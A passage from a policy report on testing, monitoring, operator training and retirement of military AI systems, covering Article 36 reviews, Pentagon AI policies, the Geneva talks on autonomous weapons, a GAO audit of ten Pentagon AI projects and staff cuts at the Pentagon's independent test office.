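When developers change a model, they change what its users need to know. In a 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations consider requalifying users, and they cite Boeing's 737 Max as a warning. Boeing added software that could move the aircraft's controls but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people, and American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

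Refresher training can follow the size of the change:

| Change | What users need before they rely on the system |
|---|---|
| Security patch, same outputs | A short notice |
| New alarm threshold | The expected number of alarms and some practice cases |
| Retrained model | Examples of what it now finds and misses, then a test with planted errors |
| Return to an old version | A reminder of the old version's faults |
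| New supplier or mission | Full requalification |

When a system is updated, users most need to know what it now does worse. Suppose an update raises a detector's overall score but makes it miss 30% of launchers instead of 10%. Experienced operators are at particular risk because they learned to rely on the older version to find launchers. A notice that reports only the higher overall score would increase that risk.

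Retraining users takes a lot of time when systems are updated often. If a unit of 40 users receives a new model every month and each user needs half a day of training on it, the unit will spend 240 working days a year on refreshers. Programmes could reduce this by grouping changes, or by giving the new version first to a few users who have completed the training.

### Measuring lost skill

People who supervise a machine get less practice at the task it performs. Hawley warns that they notice problems later, take longer to resume control, and may lose basic proficiency. Airline pilots face the same risk. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, critics argued that automation had left its pilots with too little practice to take over when the autopilot switched off.

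To measure the loss, instructors have to test how well people work without the system, both before it arrives and at intervals afterwards. They should record accuracy and speed and, in a vehicle, the time from an alert to the first correct action. If scores fall, a comparison group that still works by hand helps show whether people have lost skill or the test images have become harder. Small tests are unreliable for individuals, so averages for a whole unit are more informative. If an analyst finds 45 targets out of 50 one year and 40 the next, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

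Regular practice without the system is the obvious remedy, but routine sessions may not prepare people for the emergencies in which they have to take over. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that stretch trainees' understanding and criticises the Army's reliance on rote drills before 2003. Simulators help, but training for extreme situations in them is difficult.

When analysts lose skill, a unit may also keep a failing system in service. After new camouflage degraded the detector, analysts needed about 12 minutes per target with it and ten without it. If a year without practice has slowed their unaided work to 14 minutes, the detector will appear to save time. The unit would need its original ten-minute measurement to see that it should retrain its analysts and withdraw the detector.

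## The rules that require these measures, and how far they are followed

An army that skips the regression test on a retrained detector may break its own rules but will rarely break a treaty. Only some of an army's rules bind programme offices and commanders, and the rest are advice. Most of the rules that are public are American.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to a treaty duty to test. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

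The article does not mention testing, but lawyers can hardly review an AI-enabled weapon without test results. To judge whether a loitering munition can tell tanks from buses, they need to know how often it confuses the two, in what weather and against what background. A detector that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks will raise about 200 false alarms in a district with 10,000 such vehicles. That error rate may be acceptable if an analyst checks every alarm, but it is hardly acceptable if the weapon attacks on its own.

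Each state decides how much evidence is enough, and none has to publish its reviews. Article 36 also does not specify when an updated weapon counts as a new one. For example, if lowering a munition's alarm threshold doubles the number of civilian vehicles it flags, a state could decide that its old review still applies because the hardware and name are unchanged. Governments can also disagree about whether planning software is a means of warfare, since it shapes attacks but a person approves them.

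### What binds the Pentagon

American rules are more specific than Article 36, but not all of them are binding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for Congress, distinguishes between policies, which require officials to act, and guidance, which they may generally ignore.

In February 2020, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense set out the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability includes testing throughout a system's life cycle, and governability includes the ability to deactivate it. A second memorandum, in May 2021, reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets of "Responsible AI", which cover governance, troops' trust, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. The tenet on trust calls for a test framework that includes real-time monitoring. According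 to GAO, a 2022 plan split the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

The Responsible AI tenets do not bind teams as an order would. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 audit of Responsible AI, said of them, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". She contrasted the memo with a department instruction, but added that the department had signalled that teams should follow it (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

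The AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term Responsible AI, but GAO summarises its new emphasis as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and making objectivity a primary criterion for buying a model. Neither change helps a team find out whether a detector works, because a model can miss missile launchers whether or not its use is restricted.

Directive 3000.09 has more force. It binds the whole department and requires realistic tests before fielding, regression tests after changes, training for operators, and procedures for switching off autonomous functions. But it covers only weapons, and the revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 does not appear to be public. Britain's JSP 936 covers all defence AI.

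### Declarations between governments

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It resembles the Pentagon's principles. States that endorse it agree to test systems rigorously across their life cycles, to monitor systems that keep learning so that safety features do not degrade, to train personnel, and to be able to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The declaration is not legally binding, and it creates no body to check compliance.

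A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produced a Blueprint for Action in 2024. According to the Blueprint, humans must remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI. Its commitments on testing, continuous monitoring and training are mainly to further discussion. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China.

Support has since shrunk. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Beijing Daily report that 85 countries attended a later REAIM summit, but only 35 signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign. Signing would not have legally bound the United States, but declining was a change for a government that had led one such declaration and endorsed another.

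Lawfare reports that NATO, in its revised AI strategy, similarly aims to ensure that all AI systems follow a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Any effect will depend on what evidence members must provide and who verifies it.

### Model practices from unofficial talks

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is the most detailed international text on testing. It sets out 22 practices, which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024. They worked outside any negotiation between governments and had no power to impose the practices. According to CNAS, the participants were academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and corporate backgrounds, and earlier meetings also included Russians.

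Under *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a force should test a system before and after deployment, and again before each move to a different operational environment, "until a system's retirement". A retest of this kind might have exposed the models that usually worked in Afghanistan but usually failed in the Philippines. Test plans should also:

- set conditions for updating fielded models and define what tactical units do in the process
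- identify catastrophic errors in advance, with red teams to look for the unexpected ones
- take special care with systems that keep learning in service
- state how small the error rate of generative AI must be in weapon control and critical decision support

The experts also want governments to publish some of their methods, such as their criteria for how rigorous tests must be and their procedures for legal review. They suggest common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", which would cover whether an investigation should ever go beyond the country concerned.

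Like the American manuals, the practices contain no numbers. Errors of generative AI must stay within "negligible limits", but each force decides what counts as negligible. The list is still useful, because if American and Chinese specialists can agree on when to retest a system, the technical content is probably not the main obstacle to common rules between governments. However, specialists can agree more easily when their agreement does not bind their governments.

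### The Geneva draft of December 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

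The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it describes as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still falls in this category if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand, but probably not if a human approves each target. The draft would therefore probably not cover Maven Smart System as CSIS describes it, or an agent that drafts plans for a staff.

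Within that scope, the draft touches on most of the life cycle. Under it, states should test and evaluate weapons with realistic simulations of their use, train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, and take measures against automation bias. They should also repeat the legal check after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which would partly close the gap in Article 36. Retraining a target detector would often count as such a modification, but a security patch usually would not.

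Under the draft, states should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. That wording allows a weapon with no control link, provided it has a timer. The draft sets no failure rate for the timer, although governments have agreed on such figures in the CCW's own protocol on landmines.

Most of these provisions use the word "should". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that a few participants objected and wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. Some also argued that developers update AI continuously, so the text should require new training after modifications.

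Other provisions of the draft use stronger verbs. States must ensure individual accountability, and they must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. Although the draft does not spell this out, the duty to investigate implies keeping an archive when a model is retired, because a state that erases every copy of the model's weights may be unable to discover why the model attacked a bus, for example.

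### How little the rules contain on retirement

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Testing and monitoring | Switching off | Training | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (1977) | Yes, parties to the protocol | Legal review, which needs test evidence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pentagon principles (2020) | As policy, without procedures | Testing across the life cycle | Ability to deactivate | Staff should understand the technology | Nothing specific |
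| Pentagon memo (2021) | As policy, without procedures | Test framework with real-time monitoring | Reaffirms the 2020 principles | For users and AI staff | Nothing specific |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, the department | Realistic tests, and new tests after changes | Clear procedures for operators | Required | Nothing specific |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Testing across the life cycle, monitoring of systems that learn | Ability to deactivate | Included | Nothing specific |
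| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | No | Mainly further discussion | General safeguards against malfunction | Mainly further discussion | Nothing specific |
| Expert model practices (2024) | No | Continual, until retirement | Rollback and failsafe modes | Suggested | Only as the end of testing |
| Geneva draft (2025) | No | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Destruction of some unlawful weapons |

The phrase "life cycle" recurs in these documents and can be read generously to include the end of a system's life. But it doesn't specify who must delete the weights, whether a supplier may keep a copy, or how long the logs must be kept. The Geneva draft comes closest to a rule on disposal. It would let states keep weapons they cannot lawfully use, but only for training and developing countermeasures and in the smallest quantity necessary, and would require states to destroy them afterwards. It would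 not cover an ordinary drone retired after ten years of lawful service. Some participants considered the clause a loophole because it allows states to acquire prohibited weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair explained that it came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Part of the gap exists because diplomats care most about the moment of attack, and a retired weapon is no longer used in attacks. That reasoning fails for systems that hold a lot of data. The biometric scanners on eBay, for example, became more dangerous to the people recorded in them after their military use ended.

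### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew during the final year of the group's mandate. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

According to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)).

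Governments accepted the report by consensus without necessarily agreeing on its purpose. According to another UN transcript, Turkey put on record that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Governments could therefore accept the text either as a step towards a treaty or as a substitute for one.

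The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the wording changed over the week:

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
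| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia, which had blocked the agenda on Monday, reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" until the end. According to rumours among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold openly criticises the outcome, and part of this account comes from closed meetings, but the final wording is on record.

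The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is finished, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Governments disagree about whether the existing law of armed conflict is enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Supporters argue that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states on this side, though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that existing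 law already governs these weapons, and had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Russia's argument that existing law is enough is partly right about testing. An attacker who cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a legal review of new weapons. But existing law mostly sets the required results and leaves the method of testing open. No treaty requires a force to retest a detector before moving it from a desert to a jungle. The argument is also weaker for countries that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States. American legal reviews rest largely on Pentagon policy, which a later Secretary can rewrite, although some lawyers hold that every state has a duty to review its weapons, whether or not it has joined.

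The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have a point. The group used to formulate elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. The verb in its new mandate matters less than the angry campaigners believe, since a UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a treaty in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva group may produce a set of recommendations, and either Russia or the United States can insist on that in 2028.

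A binding protocol that copied the December draft word for word would do little for testing, because retesting after each significant update would still be only a recommendation. To require it, states would have to change "should" to "must" in the draft's paragraph on retesting. The protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. Supporters could negotiate a stricter treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends, but probably without the countries that have the most autonomous weapons.

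### Ten Pentagon projects

The best public evidence of how closely armed forces follow rules they have already accepted is an audit that GAO published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one selected project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

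Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. But according to NPR, four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Those findings are not in themselves a bad sign, because finding risks is a purpose of testing and a team that reports none may not have looked.

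The answer about requirements is hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, for these four projects, no requirements matched the tenets, which would be a more serious finding than a few mismatches. But an official might also answer that requirements were not aligned if the project had strict requirements for accuracy and reliability that were written without the memo in mind.

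Ten answers are too few to establish how common these problems are. Even if GAO had drawn the projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between 12% and 74%, and three out of ten with a share between 7% and 65%. GAO took one project from each part of the department, so an organisation with 50 projects counts no more than one with two. The officials were describing their own work and had a reason to present it favourably. Some projects were at an early stage, so an official may have been unaware of later monitoring only because it had not been planned yet.

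The survey shows that these gaps exist in some projects, including at the planning stage, when they are easiest to close. A team that postpones the decision on monitoring may build a drone with no room to store the images analysts would need to monitor the system.

The Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help such teams, received authority for ten posts in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. Oliverio also reports this shortage, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. There are 126 reported uses of AI for each of the three staff. They do not have to advise on all of them, because the individual services and agencies are responsible for carrying out the policy, but officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them.

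The division's parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head, the chief digital and AI officer, reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. This change could bring testers and developers closer together, but it also puts the same official in charge of promoting AI and overseeing part of its testing.

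GAO recommended that the AI office define roles and set a meeting schedule for the forum that discusses Responsible AI, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after GAO's report was published. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that the auditors no longer expect the Pentagon to act just because it has agreed to.

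### Cuts at the independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to be independent of the officials who want a weapon fielded. The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. It also issued the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function not required by law and to shrink to 30 civilian posts. Military Times reported 126 authorised posts before the order, which would make the cut about three-quarters. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts for that month, which would make it about two-thirds. By January 2026 the total had risen to 45.

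The recovery was uneven. The programme that assesses cybersecurity had nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, while land and expeditionary warfare had five, down from 19. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell as well, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended. By GAO's count, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more work, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

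The Pentagon now acquires many new weapons through a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips several steps of the traditional process. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route (about 14%), according to a Military Times report on GAO's June 2026 audit. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. The office's formal mandate does not cover this route, and its staff worry that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes.

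These figures measure oversight, not failures. The military services may still test the other 95 or so efforts themselves, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a problem the office had missed. Most of the evidence about consequences comes from the office's remaining staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not report how many of the 110 efforts include AI. The risk of missing a problem is still greater for AI-enabled systems, because few testers have the skills to judge a test of a trained model, and those with too many programmes have little time to learn them. Outsiders can no longer make up for the reduced oversight, because the Pentagon has stopped publishing the office's annual reports.

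In December 2025 GAO had already made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general. They are based on the practices of leading companies and would require testers to take part in early decisions about a programme, test in repeated rounds using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system), and keep collecting feedback from users. The existing policies contained some of this for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted it for major programmes and the middle tier, where most of the money goes.

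The Pentagon and the services accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy rejected a requirement for agreements with users on continuing feedback, and planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to test meetings. Requiring feedback agreements is one of the more useful measures for an AI-enabled system, because crews often see the first signs that a model no longer fits its surroundings. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, and most of the promised revisions were due between the end of that year and January 2028.

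### Whether delay is the greater danger

Hegseth accepts that faster fielding carries risks. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are in more danger without a new weapon than with an imperfect one. The record of ordinary procurement supports his impatience. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. An AI model chosen at the start of such a programme would be several generations out of date before anyone used it.

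Testers reply that tests mostly reveal delays that someone else has caused. In its December 2025 audit, GAO calls testing a "canary in the coal mine". Programmes begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform, and testing shows where those assumptions are wrong. Cutting the test would leave the defect in place. The average wait was ten years in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its procurement rules to emphasise speed, and it has since grown, so such rules do not reliably make delivery faster. This comparison cannot show what caused the longer wait, and the auditors also criticise the testers' current methods. A test at the end of development warns troops about a weapon's limits but does little to deliver a better weapon sooner.

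An AI oversight division with three employees is unlikely to be what is delaying 378 uses of AI, although Hegseth complained in January 2026 about staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years".

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how long a fault would go unnoticed without it. Suppose a test would delay a useful system by three months, there is a 20% chance that the system has a serious fault which the test would find, and a faulty system does twice as much harm each month as a sound one does good. Skipping the test gains the force three months of benefit, but adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months of benefit for every month the fault goes unnoticed. The loss equals the gain after 7.5 months. The force should therefore field the system at once if monitoring would reveal the fault within a month, but test first if nobody would notice it for a year.

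The calculation leaves out irreversible harm, such as an attack on a school, and systems that can cause it need the test even if monitoring is good. The model practices go further and recommend caution, pause and review until states have more experience with military AI. That is sensible in peacetime, or for weapons that choose their own targets, but an army at war also has to weigh the soldiers it loses during a pause.

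For most other systems, the case for fielding them quickly depends on monitoring, a working off switch and people ready to use it. A department that fields systems faster needs more of these. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not say whether their projects would be continuously monitored.
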